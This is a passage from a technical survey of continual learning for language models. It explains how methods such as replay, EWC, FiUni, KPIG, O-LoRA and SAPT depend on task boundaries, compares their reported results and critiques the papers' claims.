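Storage requirements also differ from the family ratings given by Chen and colleagues, who rate replay's storage as high and regularisation's as low. In *From Weights to Features*, EWC stores 6.5 gigabytes per task, the feature penalty on stored sequences about 1.4 gigabytes, and the version without stored data a 197-kilobyte mask. Plain replay at 2% stores 100 text examples per task, which take up negligible space compared with the first two.

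Tang and colleagues' experiments support CITB's claim that task order matters. CITB's finding about written definitions is plausible for larger models, but these newer comparisons do not test it because they do not vary the instructions. CITB's warning about unseen tasks is also untested across the three families on newer models, because *From Weights to Features* scores each method only on the tasks in the stream.

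## What each family must be told about task boundaries

CITB, TRACE and the other benchmarks described so far deliver one complete task at a time, so the training program is always given the task boundaries. A company that trains on customers' requests as they arrive usually doesn't have them. Without boundaries, some methods still work, some need changes, and others cannot run.

### Boundaries, training identities and test identities

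A method may use the task boundaries, the task identity of each training example, or the task identity of each test input. Training identities show when an earlier task returns, whereas boundaries show only that the data changed. If a stream consists of translation, then arithmetic, then translation again, a method that creates one adapter per task would create a second one for translation if it had only the boundaries.

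The usual scenario names come from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), which sorts problems by the information available at test time. The standard example splits pictures of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks, the first with 0 and 1, the second with 2 and 3, and so on. The table shows what a model must predict for a picture of a 2 in each scenario.

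| Scenario | Information at test time | Question about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The input and its task | Is this a 2 or a 3? |
| Domain-incremental | The input only, with the same possible answers in every task | Is this digit even or odd? |
| Class-incremental | The input only, with different answers in each task | Which of the ten digits is this? |

If $X$ is the set of inputs, $C$ the set of tasks and $Y$ the answers within a task, the model learns a function from $X \times C$ to $Y$ in task-incremental learning, from $X$ to $Y$ in domain-incremental learning, and from $X$ to $C \times Y$ in class-incremental learning.

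These definitions do not specify what the method is told about tasks during training. According to *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, experiments in all three scenarios normally supply the task boundaries. *Continual Prototype Evolution* (De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2020) therefore defined a fourth scenario, data-incremental learning, which is the same as the task-free setting. The method receives no information about tasks in training or testing, so it must either train on each batch as it comes or infer its own divisions.

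Instruction data fit none of these scenarios neatly. The tasks share a vocabulary, which makes them look domain-incremental, but a written definition identifies each one, as in task-incremental learning. Van de Ven and colleagues count clearly distinguishable tasks as task-incremental even without a supplied label. If an instruction such as "name the user's intent" stays the same while new domains add new intents, the problem becomes class-incremental.

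A method that needs a task number needs more than a readable instruction. If every task has one fixed definition, the developer can get the number by comparing strings. If customers write their own instructions, the developer has to group them by meaning, and the groups may be wrong.

Training data in other fields can reveal the task in a similar way. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) noted in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* that the labels in a class-incremental training batch show which task it belongs to. Training only the output units for those labels raised average accuracy on the split digits from about 20% to about 50%, without using any extra information.

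### The step that uses a boundary

Replay with per-task buffers uses a boundary when it stores a sample of the finished task. Methods that divide the replay budget between tasks also need task identities. InsCL measures a distance to every earlier task, and LAMOL gives each task its own marker. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) calls replay the strongest case of dependence on boundaries, because the boundaries determine which old data the model trains on. That is true of per-task buffers, but the dependence is also easiest to remove in replay methods. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, tabulated the requirements of 14 earlier methods. Only four could train without boundaries (ordinary replay, A-GEM, and two more elaborate replay methods, MER and GSS), and all four store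 old examples.

EWC saves its anchor weights and importance estimates at a task boundary, so it needs to be told about the boundary at the right time. In the earlier worked example, the old task leaves the first weight at 1 with an importance of 9, and the weight settles at 0.9 when the new task pulls it towards 0. If the developer saves the anchor late, when new training has already moved the weight to 0.5, the weight settles at 0.45, and the old task's loss on this weight rises by 1.36 instead of 0.045. An anchor saved too early protects weights that training on the old task has not finished adjusting.

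Distillation uses a boundary to decide when to save a copy of the old model. Buzzega and colleagues found a way around this, which they call Dark Experience Replay. Whenever their method stores an example $x$, it also stores the scores $z$ that the model gives to each possible output at that moment. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{current}} + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim M} \left\| z - h_\theta(x) \right\|^2,$$

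where $M$ is the buffer and $h_\theta(x)$ are the model's scores now. No old model is needed. The stored scores can be poor if the stream has just changed, so a second version also trains on the correct answers. The method did much better than weight penalties on image benchmarks, but it would be awkward for text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, a single 200-token response takes about 51 megabytes, and a buffer of 500 takes about 26 gigabytes.

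Among the newer constraint methods, OSFT and CPO need task boundaries because they take measurements task by task, while SST needs none because it refreshes its protected directions at fixed intervals, whatever the data.

Architecture methods need a signal for when to freeze one module and create the next, and a way to choose a module for each test input. Progressive Prompts needs the task identity of each test input. AdapterCL uses perplexity instead, and other methods use routers or keys. The table summarises the requirements. There, "If tasks return" means that boundaries are enough unless a task appears more than once.

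| Method | Boundaries in training | Identities in training | Identities at test | What happens at a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, per-task buffer | Yes | If tasks return | No | Store a sample of the finished task |
| Replay, reservoir buffer | No | No | No | Nothing |
| GEM | Yes | Yes | No | Add a constraint for the finished task |
| A-GEM, reservoir buffer | No | No | No | Nothing |
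| EWC | Yes | No | No | Save anchor weights and importance |
| Distillation from an earlier model | Yes | No | No | Save a copy of the model |
| SST, refreshed at fixed intervals | No | No | No | Nothing |
| AdapterCL | Yes | If tasks return | No | Freeze the adapter, create another |
| Progressive Prompts | Yes | If tasks return | Yes | Freeze the prompt, create another |
| O-LoRA | Yes | No | No | Freeze the module, create another |
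| MoELoRA | No | No | No | Nothing |

A method marked "No" in this table may still work poorly. MoELoRA, for example, needs no boundaries only because it never freezes its modules.

Choosing a module can also fail when training supplied no task identities. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studied image classifiers that pick from a pool of trained prompts by comparing vectors. In the task-free methods it examined, the choice of prompt had little to do with the class of the image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, final accuracy was 82.1 with the learned choice, 81.9 with one of ten prompts chosen at random, and 82.4 with a single prompt for everything. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Even DualPrompt, which had task identities in training, picked the right prompt for fewer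 than half of the test images. Text domains may be easier to tell apart, since AdapterCL chose correctly about 95% of the time and the tasks in CIFAR-100 are arbitrary groups of classes.

### How boundaries change the scores

Even when a method ignores task boundaries in training, the evaluator needs them to measure backward transfer, which compares a task's score at the end of its own stage with its final score. In the earlier example of three tasks, backward transfer was −10. Suppose the evaluator scores the same model but counts tasks 1 and 2 as a single task. The combined task's score is 60 at the end of its stage (the mean of 50 and 70) and 55 at the end of the stream, so backward transfer is −5. The final average also rises, from 63.3 to 67.5.

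*Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of effect in a real forecasting stream, where changing only the task boundaries substantially changed the error, forgetting and backward transfer of every method tested. The boundaries can also change what a model learns. Korte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network whose weights drifted smoothly, dividing the same drift into 5, 10 or 50 tasks while keeping the total amount of training the same. With finer divisions, the network ended with higher error on the parts of the drift least like the final part, but better retained the parts similar to it.

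Instruction streams also leave open where to draw task boundaries. InsCL merged 765 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks into 16, while CITB treated each task from that collection as separate. This is another reason not to compare forgetting figures across papers.

### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of a stream without needing information about its length or tasks. With a buffer of $m$ slots, it stores the first $m$ examples. After that, it stores the $n$th example with probability $m/n$, replacing a random example in the buffer.

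Every example so far then has the same chance, $m/n$, of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose that each of the first $n-1$ examples is there with probability $m/(n-1)$. A stored example loses its slot only if the method stores the newcomer (probability $m/n$) in that particular slot (probability $1/m$), which together has probability $1/n$. The old example's chance is now

$$\frac{m}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{m}{n}.$$

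Take a buffer of 500 slots and a stream of four tasks with 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 7,000 examples. The expected contents are:

| After | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 500 | | | |
| Task 2 | 250 | 250 | | |
| Task 3 | 167 | 167 | 167 | |
| Task 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 350 |

A buffer divided equally among the tasks would hold 125 examples from each. The reservoir instead holds tasks in the same proportions as the stream, so by the end 70% of its examples come from task 4, which the model has just been training on. If half of each batch is replay, the three older tasks together make up only about 15% of the last batches.

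Fifty examples may still be enough, since 20 per task worked well for Llama 2 in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Very small tasks are at greater risk. A task with 20 examples in this stream would keep one on average, with a 36% chance of keeping none.

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of filling a buffer on image streams whose classes were equally common. Reservoir sampling was the best overall, except when the buffer held fewer than about three examples per class. With one example per class on CIFAR, it scored 3.5 points below a balanced method because it often removed every example of some early classes. The problem is worse on unbalanced streams. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019), which uses gradients to choose which examples to store, reports gains of up to 15% over reservoir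 sampling on unbalanced digits.

This is less of a problem for very large buffers. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) used reservoir sampling for agents trained on 900 million frames from a sequence of tasks. Agents whose buffer held roughly one frame in 200 did only slightly worse than agents whose buffer held half the frames.

Several methods correct the imbalance. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) changes which stored example a new one replaces, to keep the classes balanced. De Lange and Tuytelaars divide the slots equally among the classes seen so far. Chaudhry and colleagues use reservoir sampling until some class has too few examples, then switch to a scheme that guarantees every class a minimum.

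All of these rely on class labels, which image datasets have but instruction data generally lacks. A developer could balance the buffer by instruction text or by clusters of similar instructions, but choosing how fine to make the clusters amounts to deciding where one task ends and another begins. If a task is rare in the stream because users seldom need it, a buffer that reflects how often each task is used may be better than a balanced one.

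### Using the loss to time consolidation

Weight penalties need a moment to consolidate, that is, to update the anchor weights and importance estimates. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, took the moment from the training loss. They started from Memory Aware Synapses, a relative of EWC that estimates a weight's importance from how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in it. Their procedure is:

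1. Keep the losses of recent batches in a sliding window.
2. When the mean and the variance of the window both fall below set thresholds, consolidate.
3. Do not consolidate again until the window's mean rises more than one standard deviation above its level at the last plateau. Such a rise suggests that different or harder data have arrived.
4. Return to step 2.

For example, if the loss had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05 at the last plateau, the method waits until the mean rises above 0.35 before it looks for another plateau.

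Without a complete old task, there is no obvious dataset on which to estimate each weight's importance. Aljundi and colleagues use a buffer of up to 100 of the hardest examples so far, and also train on them, so the method is partly replay. They average the importance estimates over consolidations because adding them up so often would make the penalty explode. Averaging avoids the build-up described earlier but weakens protection. A weight with an importance of 9 to one stage and 0 to nine others ends with an average importance of 0.9. In the worked example, the weight's value would then settle at 0.47 instead of 0.9.

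The method outperformed plain online training in both of its applications, recognising actors' faces in television series and teaching a small robot to avoid collisions. Instruction data would be harder for it. The loss on a yes-or-no task can fall close to zero, while the loss on free writing stays high even for a good model because many wordings are acceptable, so no single threshold would suit both. A change of task may also leave the loss almost unchanged, and the method would then miss it.

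Some architecture methods use the same signal. Online-LoRA freezes its current module and starts another when the loss levels off. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LargeMonitor* that signals from a model in training drift as the model changes, and can need new thresholds for each dataset. Their detector passes each batch of images through a separate, frozen vision model and compares the features with those of recent images. It reports a change when the similarity stays low for long enough.

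The frozen model removes the drift, but the detector still has settings for how large and how lasting a drop must be to count as a boundary. It was also much less accurate when its memory of recent images was small. Korte and colleagues note that every detector needs a criterion from the experimenter, and that different criteria produce different boundaries in the same stream.

### Updating the prior at every step

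Bayesian Gradient Descent, by Zeno and colleagues, applies the Bayesian argument behind EWC to single batches instead of whole tasks. It uses the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next, so it needs no consolidation step.

Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures uncertainty about the right value. At each step the method draws random weights from these distributions, averages the gradients $g$ they produce, and updates the mean:

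$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta \, \sigma^2 g.$$

The learning rate of each weight is therefore proportional to $\sigma^2$, and well-determined weights move slowly. If the loss curves upward along a weight with second derivative $h$, the update for the uncertainty works out as

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma\left(\sqrt{1 + c^2} - c\right), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2} h \sigma^2.$$

Suppose two weights both start with $\sigma = 0.1$, and the current data give the first a curvature of 100 and the second a curvature of 1. After one step, the first weight's learning rate falls to 38% of its original value and the second's to 99%. Curvature plays the same role here as importance does in EWC, but the protection grows gradually and no one has to decide when a task is over.

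Constraints can still build up, because $\sigma$ only shrinks while the curvature stays positive. A long stream would eventually make every weight that mattered for any earlier data hard to change. The method also stores two numbers per weight and computes several gradients per step, so it is unattractive for a full language model but might be practical for a small adapter.

### FiUni

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiUni, a method for language models that uses Fisher information, EWC's measure of importance, to look for task changes. FiUni computes the Fisher information of each incoming batch on the original pre-trained model to find out what kind of data the batch contains.

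For a layer with input $x$, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. FiUni averages two matrices over the batch:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\delta \delta^{\top}].$$

A standard approximation builds the layer's Fisher matrix from these two, which are far smaller than the full matrix. The main directions of $A$ describe what the layer typically receives, and those of $G$ describe which changes in its output would affect the loss most. The method then proceeds as follows:

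1. Take the top $r$ directions of $G$ and of $A$ as the columns of two matrices, $U$ and $V$. Together they are the batch's Fisher subspace.
2. Compare them with each stored pair $U_k, V_k$ from earlier in the stream, using the score
$$s = \frac{1}{2r}\left(\left\|U^{\top}U_k\right\|_F^2 + \left\|V^{\top}V_k\right\|_F^2\right),$$
where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.
3. Find the stored pair with the highest score.
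4. If the score is above a high threshold, reuse that pair's module and continue training it. If it is below a low threshold, create a new module. If it falls between the two, expand the existing module with a few new directions.

The score is 1 when two subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. If two subspaces with $r = 4$ share two directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is 0.5.

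The same directions also define the modules. Module $k$ adds $U_k R_k V_k^{\top}$ to the frozen weight matrix, and training changes only the small square matrix $R_k$. All modules stay active at test time, so the system does not have to choose one, but they can interfere with one another.

Han and colleagues illustrate FiUni's decisions on T5-base with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, using up to 1,000 examples from each of 15 classification tasks. FiUni created new modules when the stream moved from an inference task (CB) to a word-meaning task (WiC), and at the next change of task. It reused the module for Yelp reviews when Amazon reviews arrived, and expanded an existing module when one inference task (MNLI) followed another (CB), which seems sensible. On T5-Large, it created modules at two changes of task that produced no sharp peak in the loss, so a detector like Aljundi and colleagues'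 could have missed them.

The main experiments use lower thresholds than the illustration, with 0.5 for T5-Large and 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B at the low end and roughly 0.7 at the high end. A batch with a score of 0.8 would lead to expansion in the illustration but reuse in the main experiments. Related tasks mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9 and unrelated ones below 0.6, so the thresholds are reasonable for these tasks. A developer who does not know what tasks are coming would have less information for choosing thresholds.

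### FiUni's results against O-LoRA

O-LoRA is given the task boundaries during training and FiUni is not. The scores below are final averages, over three task orders for each classification stream and one for TRACE. The fourth column gives the best score among the replay-free methods other than FiUni, including O-LoRA.

| Model and stream | Sequential LoRA | O-LoRA | Best rival without replay | FiUni |
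|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, 4 tasks | 39.3 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| T5-Large, 15 tasks | 4.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| T5-Large, TRACE | 12.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 4 tasks | 74.9 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 15 tasks | 65.9 | 66.8 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1, TRACE | 28.2 | 28.5 | 33.3 | 55.2 |

Han and colleagues' claim that FiUni outperforms methods such as O-LoRA in all settings holds for the averages but not for every task order. On T5-Large with 15 tasks, O-LoRA scored higher in two of the three orders, by 69.9 to 67.1 (order 4) and 68.5 to 67.0 (order 5). FiUni's average is higher only because it won the remaining order by 70.8 to 65.3. Han and colleagues suggest that T5-Large's smaller layers run out of room for new directions in a long stream. O-LoRA is also a weak baseline on Llama 3.1, where it did worse than plain sequential LoRA on the four-task stream.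 FiUni leads the strongest competing method by 0.3 and 1.8 points on the two classification streams.

FiUni scored 55.2 on TRACE, 22 points above the best rival, but two things make this less impressive. First, according to the paper's appendix, the TRACE runs built their batches task by task because the tasks needed different batch sizes. FiUni received no task identities or boundary signals, but every batch it had to classify came from a single task. Second, the rivals' scores look too low. Single-task batches cannot explain FiUni's lead over rivals that had the actual boundaries, and in *From Weights to Features* the same Llama 3.1 8B model scored 55.6 on TRACE with sequential fine-tuning and 60.2 with O-LoRA. The two papers probably differ in training settings, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but FiUni's score is about what another group got with no protection against forgetting.

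In one 15-task run with T5-Large, FiUni trained 3.6 million parameters, compared with 35.4 million for O-LoRA. FiUni's count excludes the frozen directions, which it must also store. At the rank of 128 used for Llama, a module for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,384 trainable numbers and more than a million frozen ones. Detection also requires an extra forward and backward pass on each batch, although in the main experiments it uses only the last layer.

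### When one batch mixes tasks

The classification streams join whole tasks end to end, so a batch contains two tasks only where one task ends and the next begins. With 15 tasks of 1,000 examples and batches of 32, at most 14 of about 469 batches are mixed. FiUni also requires two consecutive batches to agree before it reuses or creates a module, so one mixed batch should not trigger a new module. The results therefore provide little evidence about streams where mixed batches are common.

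FiUni's score could lead it to choose the wrong action when a batch mixes tasks. Suppose a batch contains equal parts of two familiar tasks whose subspaces are perpendicular and equally strong. With the eight directions used for Llama, about four of the batch's top directions would come from each task. The batch would therefore score about 0.5 against either stored subspace, below the low threshold of 0.6. A run of such batches would lead FiUni to create a third module for data it already had modules for. Real tasks overlap more, which would raise the score. FiUni might then expand or reuse one task's module and train it on data from both.

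A constant mixture of two tasks would do little harm. FiUni would treat it as one task, and because the model would train on both parts together, neither would overwrite the other. A mixture that changes gradually, say from 90% translation and 10% arithmetic to the reverse, is more difficult. The score against the first stored subspace would fall slowly, and the thresholds alone would determine where the new task began.

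One possible remedy is to sort the examples before computing the score. Grouping them by instruction text might work better than scoring them one at a time, which would probably fail because Han and colleagues found that estimates from very few examples are noisy. Che and colleagues already work with streams of continuously mixed tasks for vision-language models, and these streams need methods that assign modules to individual examples instead of whole batches.

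## Why replay, adapters and regularisers are combined

StrLoRA, the method that Che and colleagues built for mixed streams, chooses among LoRA modules for each example and also penalises sudden changes in how it chooses. It therefore belongs to two of the three families, as do many recent methods for instruction data. The usual reason for combining families is that each has a weakness that another might make up for:

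| Family | Weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | It needs old data, and a small buffer protects little beyond the tasks in it | A penalty on changes in the model's other behaviour |
| Architecture | The system must choose a module for each input, and separate modules cannot learn from one another | Replay that keeps the choice accurate, or a penalty that lets modules share directions |
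| Regularisation | All tasks compete for the same weights, so constraints build up over a long stream | New parameters for each task |

Guo and colleagues describe similar difficulties in choosing the right sub-module for an input, designing a penalty that does not hinder new learning, and filling a small buffer with representative examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* that architecture methods in effect train a separate expert for each task, which helps little with tasks the model has never seen.

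The argument for combining methods is plausible, but it does not show that combinations are worth using. Two families of methods may reduce the same forgetting, in which case adding the second gains little. A combination also has the requirements of all its parts. The useful evidence comes from comparisons with simple methods and from ablations, which remove one component at a time.

### Replay with a penalty: KPIG

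*Don't Half-listen* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a failure that replay alone does not fix. A model can learn the general wording of its training instructions while the details have little effect on its answers. After training on merchant classification, a model was tested on the similar task of item classification, and 49.6% of its answers used categories that the item instruction did not allow, compared with 36.4% before training.

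Their method, KPIG (for "key-part information gain"), combines replay with a penalty:

1. GPT-4 marks the key parts of each instruction, meaning the spans that fix the content, length or format of the answer. It also rewrites the instruction in many versions.
2. Before each new task, the method samples a few examples of every earlier task and measures how much the key parts affect the model's answers.
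3. It replays examples from the tasks where they matter least.
4. It trains on the new and replayed examples with the ordinary loss plus a penalty.

The measurement in step 2 compares the probability of the correct answer when the instruction $x$ is complete and when a mask hides its key parts. For an answer $y$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$,

$$\text{Info}(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha^k p(t_k), \qquad \text{IG} = \text{Info}(y \mid x) - \text{Info}(y \mid x_{\text{masked}}),$$

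where $p(t_k)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Take $\alpha = 0.3$, the value in the English experiments, and an answer of two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 with the full instruction and 0.6 and 0.7 with the masked one, the two sums are 0.342 and 0.243, so the information gain is 0.099. A gain of zero would mean that hiding the key parts made no difference. With this $\alpha$, the first token can contribute up to 70% of the largest possible sum, so for long answers the measure depends mostly on how the answer begins.

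The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the current model and the model from before this stage:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \, \text{JSD}\left(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{masked}}), \; P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{masked}})\right).$$

It also softens both distributions, more strongly for examples with low information gain. Because the penalty applies only to masked instructions, it preserves the model's old behaviour when the details are missing but lets the model learn a new response when they are present.

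He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 88 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, one at a time, and also tested it on 40 held-out tasks. They replayed only ten examples from each of ten earlier tasks. The scores below average several measures of accuracy and text similarity. Violations are answers that are in the wrong format, outside the allowed options or too long. DYNAINST is a replay method that selects examples by how uncertain the model's predictions are.

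| Method | Trained tasks | Held-out tasks | Violations on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the stream | 43.2 | 43.8 | 1.5 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 35.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| EWC | 30.2 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| DYNAINST | 50.9 | 38.7 | 4.4 |
| KPIG without the penalty | 52.9 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| KPIG | 52.2 | 42.5 | 1.7 |
| Joint training | 59.8 | 41.4 | 4.2 |

Replay provides nearly all the benefit on the trained tasks, where the penalty lowers the score by 0.7. On the held-out tasks, the penalty adds 3.1 points and cuts violations by more than two thirds. Because the replay buffer contains nothing from the held-out tasks, this is the best evidence in these experiments that two families of methods can protect different things. Where the penalty applies also matters. A version that penalised changes on complete instructions and chose its replay examples by uncertainty scored 41.2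 on held-out tasks but only 48.3 on trained ones.

A weakness of the result is that the held-out tasks influenced the method's design. He et al. chose its settings to maximise the average score on trained and held-out tasks.

The KPIG experiments also tested whether the model would follow a changed instruction. One training task asked for the answer "User" or "Agent", and the test instruction asked for the same words in lower case. KPIG gave a lower-case answer 71% of the time, about as often as the original model (70%). DYNAINST and joint training never did. Since joint training also failed, task order is not the cause, and a method that only prevents forgetting would not fix the problem.

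### Adapters with a penalty: O-LoRA

O-LoRA freezes each task's LoRA module after training and adds up all the modules at test time. It therefore never has to choose a module, but a new module also acts on inputs from old tasks. Freezing the old modules cannot prevent this interference, so O-LoRA adds a penalty.

For an old example with input $x$ to some layer, let $\delta$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to the layer's output. Adding a new module $B_t A_t$ changes the old loss, to a first approximation, by

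$$\delta^{\top} B_t A_t x.$$

This is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to every column of $B_t$. Once the old data are gone, nobody can compute $\delta$. Wang and colleagues assume that the old module records it well enough. This is reasonable, because $B$ starts at zero and each step of plain gradient descent adds multiples of $\delta$ to its columns. So they push the new columns away from the old ones with the penalty

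$$\lambda \sum_{i<t} \left\| B_i^{\top} B_t \right\|_F^2.$$

If an old module writes along $(1, 0)$ and a new one along $(0.6, 0.8)$, their squared overlap is 0.36. If the new module writes along $(0, 1)$ instead, the overlap is zero.

Their experiments separate the effect of freezing from the effect of the penalty. These are average accuracies for T5-Large over three task orders:

| Method | Short stream | 15 tasks |
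|---|---|---|
| One LoRA trained on every task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new LoRA for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Freezing the old modules added 23 and 60 points, and the penalty added another 9 and 8. The gains were divided differently for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Wang and colleagues had first tuned on the Alpaca instructions. In one task order, separate modules without the penalty scored 33.1, which was worse than a single LoRA (46.7), while O-LoRA scored 76.8. The penalty also reduced the loss of general knowledge. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, was 37.5% before the stream. It fell to 28.6% with separate modules alone and to 33.6% with O-LoRA.

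The penalty still needs tuning. Across the three orders of 15 tasks, Wang and colleagues set its strength separately for each task, to values between 0.02 and 5. A developer who does not know which tasks are coming cannot do this in advance. Strict separation also prevents related tasks from sharing directions, and the directions eventually run out. In a layer with 1,024 output directions, rank-8 modules would fill them all after 128 tasks.

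### Looser penalties: ELLA and SpaRTA

Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, in *ELLA*, allow some overlap on purpose. Their argument is that the small changes in earlier modules mostly encode general language patterns, which new tasks can usefully share. ELLA adds up all past changes to a weight matrix, $W_{\text{past}}$, and penalises a new change $\Delta W_t$ only where the past changes were large:

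$$\lambda \left\| \Delta W_t \odot W_{\text{past}} \right\|_F^2 = \lambda \sum_{i,j} (W_{\text{past}})_{ij}^2 \, (\Delta W_t)_{ij}^2.$$

The right-hand side has the same form as EWC, with the square of each weight's past movement in place of its Fisher information. Suppose that earlier tasks moved one weight by 0.9 and another by 0.1. A new change of 0.5 in each adds 0.2025 to the penalty for the first weight and 0.0025 for the second, so the first is penalised 81 times as much. A flaw of summing past movements is that opposite changes cancel, so if one task raises a weight by 0.5 and the next lowers it by 0.5, ELLA treats the weight as unused.

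Das Biswas and colleagues report 79.9 on the four-task stream, 73.6 on 15 tasks and 40.0 on TRACE with T5-Large, without using any old data. The lead on the four-task stream depends on the rank of the modules. The average there was 79.9 at rank 8, but 75.4 at rank 4 and 77.1 at rank 16, so rank matters more than the choice between several of the competing methods.

ELLA's extra storage is listed as 4.19 megabytes, against 31.46 for O-LoRA, because ELLA keeps one running sum instead of every old module. But 4.19 megabytes is exactly the size of one 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at four bytes per number. T5-Large's attention matrices are this size, and ELLA needs a sum for each one it adapts, so its true extra storage is probably much higher.

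SpaRTA (2026) relaxes the separation in another way. It succeeds DATA, Liao and colleagues' method, which mixes two LoRA modules according to the input. In DATA, a high-rank module holds task-specific knowledge and a low-rank one holds knowledge shared across tasks. The developer can merge both into the model's weights at the end, so the finished model is no larger. SpaRTA may be little more than a new name for DATA, because the T5-Large scores with replay that Han and colleagues give for SpaRTA are identical, in every task order, to those that Das Biswas and colleagues give for DATA.

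Like O-LoRA, ELLA and SpaRTA still need task boundaries during training, so relaxing the penalty does not help when the data stream has no such boundaries.

### Adapters with generated replay: SAPT

*SAPT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines replay, adapters and regularisation, each for a different purpose. As in other key-based methods, every task has a module and a key, and a small query network computes a vector that SAPT compares with the keys to weight the modules. SAPT weights the modules during training as well as at test time, so the model learns a new task by building on the old modules that suit its inputs, while all the old modules stay frozen.

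The weak point is the query network, which keeps training. After a few tasks it gives old inputs the wrong weights, even though the modules themselves are intact. SAPT repairs this as follows:

1. While learning a task, it also trains a separate module to generate inputs like that task's inputs, without answers.
2. At the end of the task, it stores the average weights that the task's inputs receive.
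3. During later tasks, it generates old inputs and computes their current weights.
4. It penalises the KL divergence between the current weights and the stored ones.

For example, suppose the query network gave task 2 inputs weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the first two modules. During task 3, the network has changed and gives similar inputs weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on three modules. The penalty pushes these weights back towards 0.2, 0.8 and 0.

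Zhao and colleagues tested the method with T5-Large on two streams of 15 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. One consists of Super-NaturalInstructions tasks such as writing dialogue, summarising and extracting information, and the other of classification tasks. The scores are final averages over two orders:

| Method | Instruction tasks | Classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA trained in sequence | 6.4 | 9.7 |
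| O-LoRA | 25.9 | 69.2 |
| Replay of real examples | 35.4 | 71.3 |
| SAPT without the penalty on generated inputs | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| SAPT with ordinary replay instead of that penalty | 45.4 | 76.9 |
| SAPT with separately trained modules, choosing only one | 44.4 | 67.8 |
| SAPT | 51.5 | 82.0 |

Combining methods clearly helps on the instruction tasks, where SAPT beats replay by 16 points. Without the penalty on generated inputs, SAPT learns each new task as well as the full method does, but its final score is 11.1, barely above that of a single unprotected LoRA. The score drops because the query network no longer selects the right adapters, although the adapters themselves have forgotten nothing. Using generated inputs only to correct this selection also works better than ordinary replay, by 6.1 and 5.1 points.

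SAPT also addresses the complaint that isolated modules do not help with new tasks. It averaged 28.7 on 15 unseen tasks of the same kinds as the training tasks, compared with 19.7 for O-LoRA and 7.0 for the untrained model.

SAPT computes the average weights it stores from each task's test inputs, which is a small leak of test data. Its 82.0 on the classification stream exceeds the 76.5 that Wang and colleagues report for joint training on the same 15 datasets, so some of the score probably comes from different training settings. The method needs task identities during training and keeps two modules for every task, one to answer and one to generate. Zhao and colleagues expect this growth to become a problem with hundreds of tasks.

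### How much a second family adds

A strong simple baseline is one LoRA trained on the new data plus a small replay buffer. Wang and colleagues made O-LoRA look far better than replay, with 75.8 against 57.8 on the short stream and 69.6 against 54.2 on 15 tasks. Their replay baseline seems to have been weak. In the comparison table that Han and colleagues published with FiUni, their boundary-free method, a single LoRA with replay scores 73.3 and 73.6 and beats O-LoRA on both streams. The relevant rows of that table are:

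| Method | T5-Large, 4 tasks | T5-Large, 15 tasks | T5-Large, TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B, 4 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, 15 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA | 39.3 | 4.2 | 12.1 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| One LoRA with replay | 73.3 | 73.6 | 34.0 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| O-LoRA | 72.0 | 67.9 | 23.1 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 28.5 |
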